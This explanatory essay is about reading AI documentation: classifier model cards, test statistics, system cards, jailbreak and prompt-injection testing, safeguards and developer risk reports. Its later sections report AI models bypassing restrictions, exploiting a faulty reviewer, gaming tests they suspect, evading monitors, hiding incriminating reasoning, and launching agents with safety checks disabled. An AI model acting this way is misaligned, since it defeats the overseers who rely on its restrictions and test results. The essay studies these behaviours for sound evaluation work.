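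The card covers the classifier's design, intended uses and known limitations. Its main measures are precision (PPV) and recall (sensitivity), and it describes in detail how improving one worsens the other. A platform needs that detail to choose a threshold. A service with two reviewers may want a high threshold to limit false flags, while a hotline that already reviews every report could use a low one to decide which reports to read first. The card also reports results for photographs and AI-generated images, and by estimated age, race and sex.

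OpenAI evaluated its new classifier offline, on images held back from training, and online, on images that users had uploaded. From the online evaluation, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, and that each flag was about twice as likely to be right (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026).

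These are one result, because a tool that makes the same number of correct flags with only 52% as many flags in total must have 1.9 times the precision (1 ÷ 0.52). The improvement is also relative. If 5% of the old tool's flags were correct, about 10% of the new tool's would be, and reviewers would still spend most of their day on harmless images. If 40% of the old tool's flags were correct, the new tool would reach 77%.

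The online test uses the real mix of images, which the offline test can't reproduce. ROOST notes that the card explains why precision on a held-out set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. But sensitivity is hard to measure on real traffic because reviewers normally see only flagged images, so nobody knows how many abusive images both tools missed. A test set in which experts have labelled every image can be used to measure sensitivity, so a buyer needs both tests.

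Three early partners also reported results, according to Newsroom America. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. Invideo AI said one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These figures measure different things. The 72% is precision at a high threshold, the 90% is sensitivity for one type of image, and the one in four depends partly on invideo AI's rules for banning people. Readers cannot use any of them to predict results on another platform.

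### Why Mitchell and her co-authors praised the card

Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card paper, was also among the writers who welcomed OpenAI's card. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) argued that platforms finally had the information they needed to set thresholds and decide when to bring in human reviewers. They also credited OpenAI with publishing an embarrassing result. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported.

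The classifier missed 38.7% of the abuse images in the Black-tagged group, between 2.5 and 4 times the rate for the other groups. An overall sensitivity figure could easily have hidden this difference. If one abuse image in ten were in that group and the classifier caught 88% of the rest, it would still have caught 85% overall.

Rodriguez and colleagues still wanted OpenAI to investigate the cause and demonstrate improvement. They also objected to the categories, since US racial labels don't measure what a person looks like. In April, François and colleagues had asked for results by skin tone, which would be more informative about an image classifier. Because other developers publish nothing similar, a buyer who rejects OpenAI's tool over this result may choose a worse one.

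OpenAI also hadn't tested the classifier on video, and ROOST says the card acknowledges weaker performance on images of the youngest children. The card calls for shared, independent benchmarks, but these are difficult to create because possessing the test images is a crime in most countries. François and colleagues proposed that a trusted organisation, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), keep a secure set of verified images. Developers would submit their models and get back results in a standard format without handling the images. That would make products comparable, though someone would have to update the set as offenders produced new kinds of images.

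The praise comes from people with relevant expertise, but not all of them are disinterested. Camille François, a co-author of both articles, is the founding president of ROOST, which connected OpenAI's classifier to its own software for the launch. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier, so it wasn't fully independent either. The card is still much more useful than no card, and the poor result for Black-tagged images makes it more credible, because a company would probably have left that result out of an advertisement.

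### How much can a small test prove?

A perfect test result can come from a system that fails fairly often. If a system fails at random in a share f of cases, its chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of f above which a perfect result would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n.

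By the rule of three, a system with no failures in 30 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 10%. After 300 trials without a failure, that upper limit falls to about 1%. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports tests of the image generator and its surrounding filters, using prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In the extremism category, the share of prompts that led to an unsafe image reaching the user was 0.00%, down from 2.56% for the previous version. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but the smallest number that fits all its percentages for the category is 39. If that is right, the earlier version failed on one prompt and the new one on none. By the rule of three, zero failures in 39 prompts is still consistent with a failure rate of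 nearly 8%. OpenAI warns that sample sizes vary between categories and reports that none of the differences in how often unsafe images reached users is statistically significant.

The rule also applies only if the trials are independent and resemble the cases the reader cares about. Thirty versions of the same prompt are closer to one trial than to 30. The prompts in OpenAI's test were deliberately difficult, and the company says the results don't represent how often such prompts arise in ordinary use.

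Measuring what a classifier misses in real traffic has the same problem. Suppose a platform checks 3,000 unflagged images and finds no abuse. Under the rule, the rate of abuse among unflagged images could still be as high as one in 1,000. If only one upload in 10,000 is abusive, the platform would probably have found nothing even if the classifier had missed every abusive image.

Results for individual groups are more prone to sampling error than the overall result, because each group is only part of the test set. A sensitivity of 61.3% could mean 19 correct flags out of 31 images or 1,900 out of 3,100. The 95% confidence interval (a range that would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated tests) is roughly 44% to 76% with 31 images and about 60% to 63% with 3,100. Developers should therefore publish the number of cases in each group as well as the percentage.

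A large sample doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for stereotypes about Christian and Muslim men and women. When they asked it to continue a story, it used stereotyped words in more than 5% of its answers for at least one occupation or other subdivision in every group they examined. When they asked for a human resources memo, the rate stayed below 5% for all of them. An auditor who used only one kind of prompt could in good faith have passed or failed the model, depending on the prompt. Their study covered text-generating systems, but developers of single-task systems make similar choices, such as which hospitals to include or when to start counting predictions.

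### A checklist for a reported test

The eight items below apply to any system with one defined task. If a test report omits the threshold or the population, a deployer can't estimate how many alerts it will get or how many will be correct. It should then ask the developer or run its own test before relying on the system.

| Item | What the report should state | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The exact version and settings, and whether they match the product on sale | Epic changed its model in 2022, so the Michigan results describe an earlier version. |
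| Data | Where the test cases came from, how many there were, who decided the right answers and how, and whether any were also in the training data | A different definition of sepsis can change the score without any change to the model. |
| Population | Who or what the cases represent, and how common the target was | A test set that is half abuse images will make precision look far too high. |
| Threshold | The score that triggers an alert, with sensitivity and specificity at that score | An AUC alone doesn't show how many alerts staff will get. |
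| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, or at least the number of cases and failures | No failures in 39 trials still allows a failure rate of nearly 8%. |
| Results by group | Error rates and the number of cases for each relevant group | A sensitivity of 85% overall can hide 61% for one group. |
| Who ran the test | Whether the developer, a partner or an outsider chose the cases and analysed the results, and who paid | Epic reported an AUC of at least 0.76; outsiders in Michigan found 0.63 for whole hospital stays. |
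| Closeness to real use | Whether the test used old records, live cases or a trial of what users did, and when the predictions came | A correct sepsis alert is of little use if the doctor has already ordered treatment. |

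## How do system cards report the testing of general-purpose models?

A general-purpose model has no single task, so one pair of figures like sensitivity and specificity can't describe how well it works. Its system card instead reports many separate tests, each of a different kind of behaviour, and usually gives the previous model's scores for comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, is a recent example. Most paying ChatGPT customers get Sol, and free users get Luna, which is cheaper to run. The main parts of the card are:

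| Part | What OpenAI tests |
|---|---|
| Safe completions | Whether the model handles difficult requests safely, with separate tests for users under 18 and for images |
| Robustness | Whether people can talk the model out of its rules, and whether text that it reads can hijack it |
| Health | How well it answers questions about physical and mental health, including in conversations with simulated users who push it towards bad answers |
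| Hallucinations | How often it makes things up, using cases that users flagged |
| Alignment | Whether it obeys restrictions and warnings while it works, and whether it admits that something went wrong |
| Dangerous capabilities | Whether it is good enough at hacking, at biology and chemistry, or at improving AI to need extra safeguards |

OpenAI rated both models "High" for hacking and for biology and chemistry, but not for improving AI, according to 鲍 (Bao)'s article about the card on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. Much of the safety work came from GPT-6 Astra, a larger model released a month earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how several of the tests work.

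### A jailbreak test

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own safety rules. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test uses attackers from the company's red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). They converse with the model and change their approach based on its answers. OpenAI scores each answer by whether it could meaningfully help with the harmful request.

The attacker gets n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. A model that resists each attempt with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, would succeed 90% of the time against ten attempts but only 37% of the time against 100. The result is therefore a curve showing the success rate for each value of n. Bao reports that both new models did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every value OpenAI tried.

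OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that also screen conversations in ChatGPT, so real attackers should find ChatGPT harder to jailbreak. But they can also invent methods that OpenAI's attackers never tried, so a better curve doesn't show how often jailbreaks succeed in the product. OpenAI tested Astra with attackers that had played no part in training it, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned their methods.

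In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI reports the average rate at which its models resist individual attacks, which Bao gives as 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. If attacks succeeded independently at the average rate, an agent running on Sol that read 24 pages containing such attacks would have about an even chance of obeying at least one of them. The average may also overstate the models' resistance, since OpenAI uses GPT-Red, its automated attacker, both to train its models against injection and to test them.

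### A test of whether models heed warnings

The "Respecting Warnings" test is about what a model does when it meets a restriction in the course of its work. OpenAI counts how often the model gets past the restriction anyway, so the score depends on its actions more than on how well it writes. Bao reports these results at maximum reasoning effort, the setting that lets the model think longest:

| | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 |
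|---|---|---|
| Sol | 34% | 28% |
| Luna | 27% | 15.9% |

Luna improved by about two-fifths and Sol by less than a fifth. Sol still bypassed the restriction in more than a quarter of trials.

Luna appears to be better behaved than Sol, but it may only be less able. The percentage excludes failed attempts to get round a restriction, and Luna scored 44.66% on ExploitBench, one of OpenAI's tests of hacking ability, while Sol scored 82.62%. A reader would need to know how often each model tried to get round a restriction to tell whether Luna is better behaved.

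The 28% also isn't the share of ordinary tasks in which Sol breaks a rule, because most requests to a chatbot involve no restriction of this kind and OpenAI ran the test without the controls it uses in its products. The test still gives a company reason not to rely on a written warning alone to keep an agent out of its payroll files.

A related test checked whether models would exploit a badly configured automatic reviewer. Both GPT-5.6 models did so in 0.3% of scenarios, and the GPT-6 models never did. By the rule of three, OpenAI would need about 1,000 scenarios without a failure to show that the true rate had fallen below 0.3%.

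### Comparing one developer's results with another's

Suppose the phone company from earlier wants to know whether Sol or a competitor's model would be safer for its customer-service agent. OpenAI's main safety benchmarks use conversations modelled on difficult cases from its own products, and a competitor can't run these benchmarks unless OpenAI shares them. The competitor will have its own private tests, so the company may find two long lists of results with almost no tests in common.

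*Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), published in September in the newsletter Free Systems, describes why developers' benchmark scores are hard to compare. Two developers reporting the same benchmark may use different versions of it, run only some of its tasks, give their models different tools, or let one model reason for longer. These choices can affect the scores more than the difference between the models does. For example, a model that solves 60% of coding tasks on its first try would solve about 99% if it got five independent tries at each task and the developer counted the best one.

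The cards are also long. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words, which would take an ordinary reader more than 30 hours to read. Some developers mostly report what their models can do, while others give more space to safety tests or the decision to release. The number of measurements they report ranges from a handful to dozens.

In Free Systems' *Model Cards*, Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful parts of each system card onto a card the size of a Pokémon card. The collection has 28 cards covering models from nine developers. The one for GPT-6 Astra has a capability rating of 99, a score of 99.9 on the ARC-AGI-3 test, and a short note that the model still leaves substantial work unfinished in tests of business processes. OpenAI's system card for the model is about 28,000 words long.

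The trading cards are a much quicker way to learn roughly what a model is good at, but they can't fix weaknesses in the underlying evidence. If two developers tested their models under different conditions, that difference remains when the scores appear side by side, and it is harder to notice because the cards omit the caveats. The collection is more reliable for its other purpose, showing what each developer reports and where there are gaps.

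Scores are also hard to compare over time, even within one company. Once most models score close to 100% on a test, developers replace it with a harder one, and the old scores are no longer useful as a baseline. OpenAI retired two of its prompt injection tests for this reason. It also warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that scores from different cards are generally not directly comparable. It reported in September that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, and in October that Sol resisted 97.13%. Sol's reported failure rate is about 14 times Astra's, but the difference may reflect changes in the testing.

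Public tests would make it easier to compare models from different developers. In September, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, which it developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). The benchmark covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, and the October card has a section on it. Because the benchmark is open, another developer could run it on its own model, but a fair comparison would require the same settings and the same grader.

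### What developers test and what people use

Testers may examine a different version of a model from the one that is released. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, gives results for what it calls a "representative launch candidate". SecureBio needed access before the launch for its findings to be useful in planning it, but a developer can still change a model after early testing.

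SecureBio also tested with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off because, as with the early version of GPT-4, the underlying hazards are easier to see without safeguards. OpenAI turns off system-level safeguards when it tests with challenging prompts, to check that the model behaves acceptably by itself. However, it kept the protections for users under 18 in place when it ran its tests for that age group. One table in a card can therefore give results for the model alone, while the next gives results for the model with some of its safeguards.

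Tests also use different reasoning settings. In its August card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported safety results at the lowest setting because that covers the vast majority of use, while the warnings test above used the highest. Results at the highest setting are more informative for a company whose agent reasons at length about every step, but not for most people who ask ChatGPT about a rash.

A model's name doesn't always identify a version either. In August 2026, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the July version in Codex, its coding product. GPT-6 Sol first appeared in an appendix to the Astra card on 22 September, then in its own card on 7 October. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) described another Sol on 17 November. Some cards also depend on earlier ones. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, describes the approach to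 safety as largely the same as in two previous cards, so a reader needs all three.

Cards also change after publication. OpenAI added six entries to the Astra card's change log in the card's first four weeks. One recorded a correction to the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because OpenAI had set the test up wrongly. The card had shown the wrong scores for 19 days. Another recorded a new appendix on a new product, a set of always-on agents built on Astra. Keeping a log is good practice because readers can see what changed and when, but a copy of the card saved on release day includes none of these changes.

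### The GPT-5 addendum on sensitive conversations

Developers sometimes change a model after release and then have to revise its documentation. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said in the system card that it was still working on better tests for mental and emotional distress. It updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the versions from before and after the update. It was published on 27 October, more than three weeks after people began using the new version.

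The addendum introduced two tests. One covers unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and the other covers conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI created them for the update and then ran them on the August version as well. Except in the last two rows, the scores below are the share of answers that didn't break OpenAI's rules:

| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
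|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Factual questions, answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Factual questions, answered falsely | 0.49 | 0.52 |

In the mental health test, the share of answers that broke the rules fell from 73% to 7%. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use.

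Choosing the cases this way also favours the new version. A test made from one model's mistakes will be hard for that model, and a model with different weaknesses would score better even if it made as many mistakes overall. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in the Astra card, where older models did badly on jailbreaks designed to defeat them. The October version of GPT-5 was an update rather than a new model, so most of the old weaknesses would probably have remained if nobody had worked on them. Gains this large are good evidence that the work helped, but they don't show how much it helped in ordinary conversations.

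OpenAI also reported a broader 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of what it wanted. On the two new tests, rule-breaking answers fell by 90% and 95%. The addendum doesn't explain how OpenAI calculated the broader figure and refers readers to a blog post for more about the work.

Other language models graded the answers. That lets OpenAI grade far more answers than experts could read, but the graders make mistakes, which matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the October version broke the rules in 5% of the emotional reliance cases and the grader flagged only half of them. The published score would be 0.975, almost exactly what OpenAI reported. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to publish how often the grader agreed with human experts on the same answers.

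The last two rows of the table in OpenAI's addendum, which are easy to overlook in a document about distress, show that the new version did slightly worse on short factual questions. False answers rose by three points and correct answers fell by two. The test has about 4,000 questions, so the rise is probably not chance, though the fall might be. A company using the model to look up facts might care more about these results than about anything else in the addendum.

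### When models suspect a test

A test result predicts a model's behaviour only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. This is a safe assumption for a sepsis alert, which cannot detect that it is being tested. Some general-purpose models can, and the text they produce shows it. The Astra card describes the model reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored instead of only doing the task, which OpenAI calls "verbalized metagaming". OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the result. Campsie and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported similar behaviour in its own models.

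A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s of the test cases. It fails at rate a when it suspects one and at rate b when it doesn't. Then:

measured failure rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a model suspects a test in 60% of test cases and never fails in those, but fails in 5% of the rest. The developer would measure a failure rate of 2%. In real use, the model might almost never suspect a test, and it would then fail about 5% of the time, two and a half times the rate reported in its system card. A larger test sample wouldn't correct this difference.

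Suspicion can also make a model look worse. According to Bao, OpenAI found that the GPT-6 models sometimes mistook an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. A model should ignore instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page, but it should obey a genuine warning from the system it is working in. A model that mistakes such a warning for an attacker's instructions would fail the warnings test because of a habit that helps it pass the injection test. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes the results a less certain guide to behaviour outside the tests.

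Developers can count how often a model writes that it suspects it is being tested, but they can't count the suspicions it doesn't write down. OpenAI revised the Astra card six days after publication to clarify that the measurement covered only the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there, so a low count could mean that the model rarely suspects a test or that it rarely mentions its suspicion.

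Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, since tasks taken from real work should be harder to recognise as tests. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is among the more persuasive results in the card, but fewer flags could partly reflect misbehaviour that nobody caught, because the card also reports that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. OpenAI points out that the evasion happened largely in tests that instructed the model to evade, and its other tests also found Astra less likely to break security and safety restrictions. The improvement is therefore probably real, though it may be smaller than the flag counts suggest.

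### Standard forms for reporting tests

Several researchers have proposed that developers answer a fixed set of questions about each test, much as a datasheet does for a dataset. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, a proposal from Meta, set out 27 questions in five groups, some mandatory and some recommended. They argue that model cards include test results but have no structured way to report how the developer got them. Applied to OpenAI's warnings test, their five groups would raise questions like these:

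| Group | Example for the warnings test |
|---|---|
| Context: who made the test, when and why | Did OpenAI build it to guide training, or to decide whether a model was ready for release? |
| Scope: what it measures | Does it measure obedience, hacking skill or both? |
| Structure: what it consists of | How many scenarios are there, and did people or programs write them? |
| Method: how it works | What counts as getting past a restriction, and who or what decides? |
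| Alignment: how far to trust it | Would a second run give the same result, and had the model trained on similar cases? |

Bordes and colleagues used the form to describe three well-known benchmarks: one for recognising images, one for writing code, and one in which a language model judges conversations. The form worked for all three, but it makes only the descriptions uniform. Two developers could each complete it perfectly and still have run tests with nothing in common. Readers could at least see from the completed forms that the scores should not be compared.

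If a developer publishes its test questions, other people can check them and run the test themselves, but the questions may end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well from memory. Keeping the questions private avoids this but makes them hard for outsiders to check.

Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon pose a further difficulty because publishing the questions may be dangerous. In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard that starts with this field. Under the standard, developers should explain which threat a test is relevant to, what result would be worrying, how they built and graded the test, and how human experts or other models performed on it. They should also report the uncertainty in the scores and what they concluded from the results. The standard includes a three-page template.

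STREAM also calls for reports to state which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and how much effort the testers put into getting its best performance. Without those details, a low score on a virology test could mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, that it refused to answer, or that the testers prompted it poorly. SecureBio gave the first two details, stating that the model was a launch candidate and that its filters were disabled.

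Both forms are voluntary, and developers can meet parts of them without adopting either. In the Astra card, OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for one set of jailbreak tests, explains which tests ran without the production safeguards, and keeps a dated record of corrections. The addendum on sensitive conversations, published five weeks before Eval Factsheets, would leave more of the forms' questions unanswered. In it, OpenAI says what the new tests cover and that language models graded them, but not which models, how many conversations each test contains, or what the margins of error are. A reader therefore can't tell whether the small decline on extremism, from 0.933 to 0.925, was a side effect of the update or chance.

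## How do documents describe risk controls, and who checks the description?

When tests show that a model could help someone do serious harm, its developer can keep it private, limit who uses it or add safeguards. If the developer adds safeguards, the documents have to explain what they do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November launch page for the company's most capable public model, describes the general-use version as having "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards". Like the CV tool's promise of better candidates, "strong" is too vague for an auditor to test.

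### What a safeguard claim should contain

Seven facts make a safeguard claim useful. Here they are for an invented safeguard in the phone company's customer-service agent:

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| The harm it addresses | Customers persuade the agent to give them credit that the company doesn't owe them. |
| Where it acts | In the billing software, which rejects any credit above €50 whatever the agent writes. |
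| How the developer tested it | Testers demanded undeserved credit in 2,000 conversations with the finished agent. They got some in 14, and never more than €50. |
| How often it blocks harmless requests | Of the customers who were owed a refund, 3% had to wait for a human because the amount was above the limit. |
| Who is exempt | Staff on the complaints team can approve up to €500. |
| What risk remains | Small undeserved credits, including repeated ones to the same customer. |
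| What would trigger a change | Undeserved credits of more than €2,000 in a month. |

The phone company can use this to estimate its losses. If it has 100,000 conversations a month and 1% of them involve such a demand, the agent should give about seven undeserved credits (100,000 × 0.01 × 0.007), costing at most €350. If losses reached €2,000, either far more customers were making the demand than the company assumed, or the test had missed something.

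It matters where a safeguard acts because developers often use several at once. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and a separate classifier catches 95% of the same requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.5% of dangerous requests get past both (10% × 5%). If the model would also answer every request the classifier misses, 5% get through, ten times as many. The developer has to test the whole system to find out which figure is closer.

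### Two published figures

Headline figures about safeguards often cover only one of the seven facts. In July 2026 Anthropic brought back an earlier version, Fable 5, after US export controls prompted by a particular jailbreak. A new classifier blocked that jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This is a good result against one known attack, but it doesn't measure how much harmless work the classifier would also stop. Many users decided that the model had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account, describes how an outside tester found that the model was the same but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8.

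Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks in Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The percentage doesn't show how the risk changed. Suppose the safeguards had been blocking 10,000 requests a week, ten of them dangerous. After the cut they would block 1,500, and anywhere from zero to ten of the 8,500 newly allowed requests could be dangerous. Finding out how many would require a test on labelled examples, as with OpenAI's image classifier, and readers would need that result alongside the 85%.

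### One model with two levels of safeguards

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

Fable and Mythos share identical weights, so running the same test on both shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. Anthropic published such a comparison for version 5.1, though few developers measure the effect of a safeguard this way. paddo reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, because the cyber safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

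Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and notes which of the two Anthropic used in each test. The Mythos results show what the model can do, and the Fable results show what most customers will get. Anthropic also warns that the cyber safeguards will still block some harmless requests, less often than Fable 5's did at launch but more often than those of Opus 5, another Claude model. These figures are again relative, so a security firm would have to try Fable on its own work to learn how often the safeguards interrupt that work.

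The exemptions are also wider than they appear from the access rules. Direct access to Mythos 5.1 requires vetting, but every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, which uses the model to scan code for weaknesses and suggest repairs for a human to review. This may well be a sensible way to give defenders the model's abilities without direct access, but a reader who saw only that Mythos was "limited to vetted individuals and organizations" would underestimate how many people benefit from it.

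Anthropic's June system card for Fable 5 originally described a safeguard that users couldn't see. It reduced the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models and would "not be visible to the user", according to a passage that a reader copied into the Hacker News discussion *System Card*. An engineer comparing models for such work would have tested answers that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Two days after publication, Anthropic noted in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) that the card had described an initial version of the safeguard. In the revised version, Anthropic passes these requests to an Opus model, as it does with others that Fable won't answer. Outsiders would probably never have learned of the hidden version if Anthropic hadn't described it in the card.

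### From a threshold to a safeguard

A safety framework states which dangerous abilities a developer will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic has had one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so in November it had to decide whether Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2.

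Much of the evidence came from an exercise in which people used the model on difficult research problems. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare-earth metals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blogger's detailed review, quotes the main results from the 5.2 card:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4.
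- Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of the 16 in the other, said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- No report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated how original its ideas were.

The model therefore seems to have cut about three weeks of work to two days, but experts doubted that the plans were feasible. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging novelty and which technical details mattered. That is not enough to replace a rare expert, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

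The evidence on speed is weaker than it looks, because participants were guessing how they would have done without the model. A group that worked without it would be a better comparison. The low feasibility scores could also understate what the model can do, because the teams had significant operational problems that Anthropic attributes partly to its products and tools.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what score would have changed it. For example, outsiders can't tell whether a highest feasibility score of 5 out of 10 would have been enough. Without a known threshold, each model can be slightly better than the last and still be declared safe for the same reason.

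Such a number is hard to set in advance, though, and may not settle the matter. In September, Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign. The score fell within the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the targets were simulated rather than human. Both reasons are plausible. But Anthropic chose the test and discounted the result only after seeing it, so readers have to rely partly on its good faith. It would help if Anthropic named the next test before the next model arrives.

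The judgement determines the safeguards. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it held its view on CB-2 "with some uncertainty" and kept "the same" biological safeguards it had deployed with Fable 5. Anthropic had loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards weeks earlier, and it is unclear from the card's summary whether "the same" means the original safeguards or the looser ones. A verified life-science organisation can use Mythos with fewer restrictions.

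### How Anthropic states its uncertainty

Anthropic mostly expresses its confidence in words rather than numbers. In the September card, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Readers can't tell how much the estimate rose, because "very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million. The rating for Mythos 5.2 was again "low".

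Anthropic also wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. How reassuring this is depends on how hard people looked for one. The card describes those efforts in separate sections on internal and external attempts to get past the cyber safeguards.

While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rare ones in which it launched other agents with the checks disabled. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task. They occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs of the model), which would mean fewer than 1,000 cases in ten million completions. As with OpenAI's flag counts for Astra, the figure covers only what the monitors caught. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1's skill at completing covert side tasks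 undetected as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Risk reports

A system card describes one model at release. In a periodic risk report, a developer assesses its models together, including how its own staff use them, and argues for a conclusion about the total risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2", and includes notes on how the company treats unreleased models. Those notes matter because a model can do damage inside a company months before the company publishes its system card.

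Anthropic divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, several with subclaims. Claim 3 is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that the company doesn't know about. Claim 6 is that if such misalignment did exist, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends mostly on Claim 3, and less on the safeguards than a reader might expect.

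In an example with invented numbers, a 1% chance of hidden misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail to prevent a catastrophe give a combined risk of 0.4%. If the chance of hidden misalignment is really 10%, the risk is 4%, even though the safeguards are just as good. A critic can challenge one claim instead of the whole document, and Anthropic helps by listing weak points, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

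The August report also lists changes to the safety framework, including new definitions of the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. A reader comparing two documents should check these changes first, since a model can be below a threshold in both either because its abilities barely changed or because the developer moved the threshold.

Mowshowitz had doubted that risk reports would be worth much. He changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report* because Anthropic's 186-page report contained a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that the company didn't have to disclose. But he approved of it only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers can't check from the document alone.

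### What outside reviewers did before autumn 2026

Outsiders had some access before this year's arrangements. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, also reviewed developers' arguments. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger of AI automating AI research, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the ways the updated review anticipated.

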